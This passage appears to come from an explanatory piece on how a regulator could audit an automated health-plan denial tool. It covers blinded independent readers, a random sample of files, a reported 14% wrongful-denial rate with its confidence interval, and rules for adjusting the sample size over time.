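Readers would receive all the files in mixed order, without the tool's recommendation, the final decision or anything dated after it. They would record whether the request met the plan's rules and which page they based that judgment on. The second readers would not see the first verdicts, and a third reader would settle disagreements. The regulator could then use the settled verdicts to correct the single readings, with the same formula used to correct an inexpensive check, though 100 files allow only a rough correction.

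The regulator would calculate the published rate of wrongful denials only from the randomly selected files. If it also had a check that ran on every denial, it could use the random files to correct that check's results. It would list the causes of error found in the targeted files separately, so that nobody mistakes those files' high error rate for the tool's.

Using the figures from the earlier example, the regulator would report that 14% of the tool's denials refused requests that met the plan's rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 17%. That is about 7,000 people, with a plausible range of 5,500 to 8,500. The regulator would publish the rate together with the readers' instructions, their scores on the test files and how closely they agreed with one another.

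The regulator could reduce the core from 400 files to 200 once the top of the interval had stayed below a preset limit for two years. It would return to 400 after a major software update, a new type of care or a sudden rise in denials.
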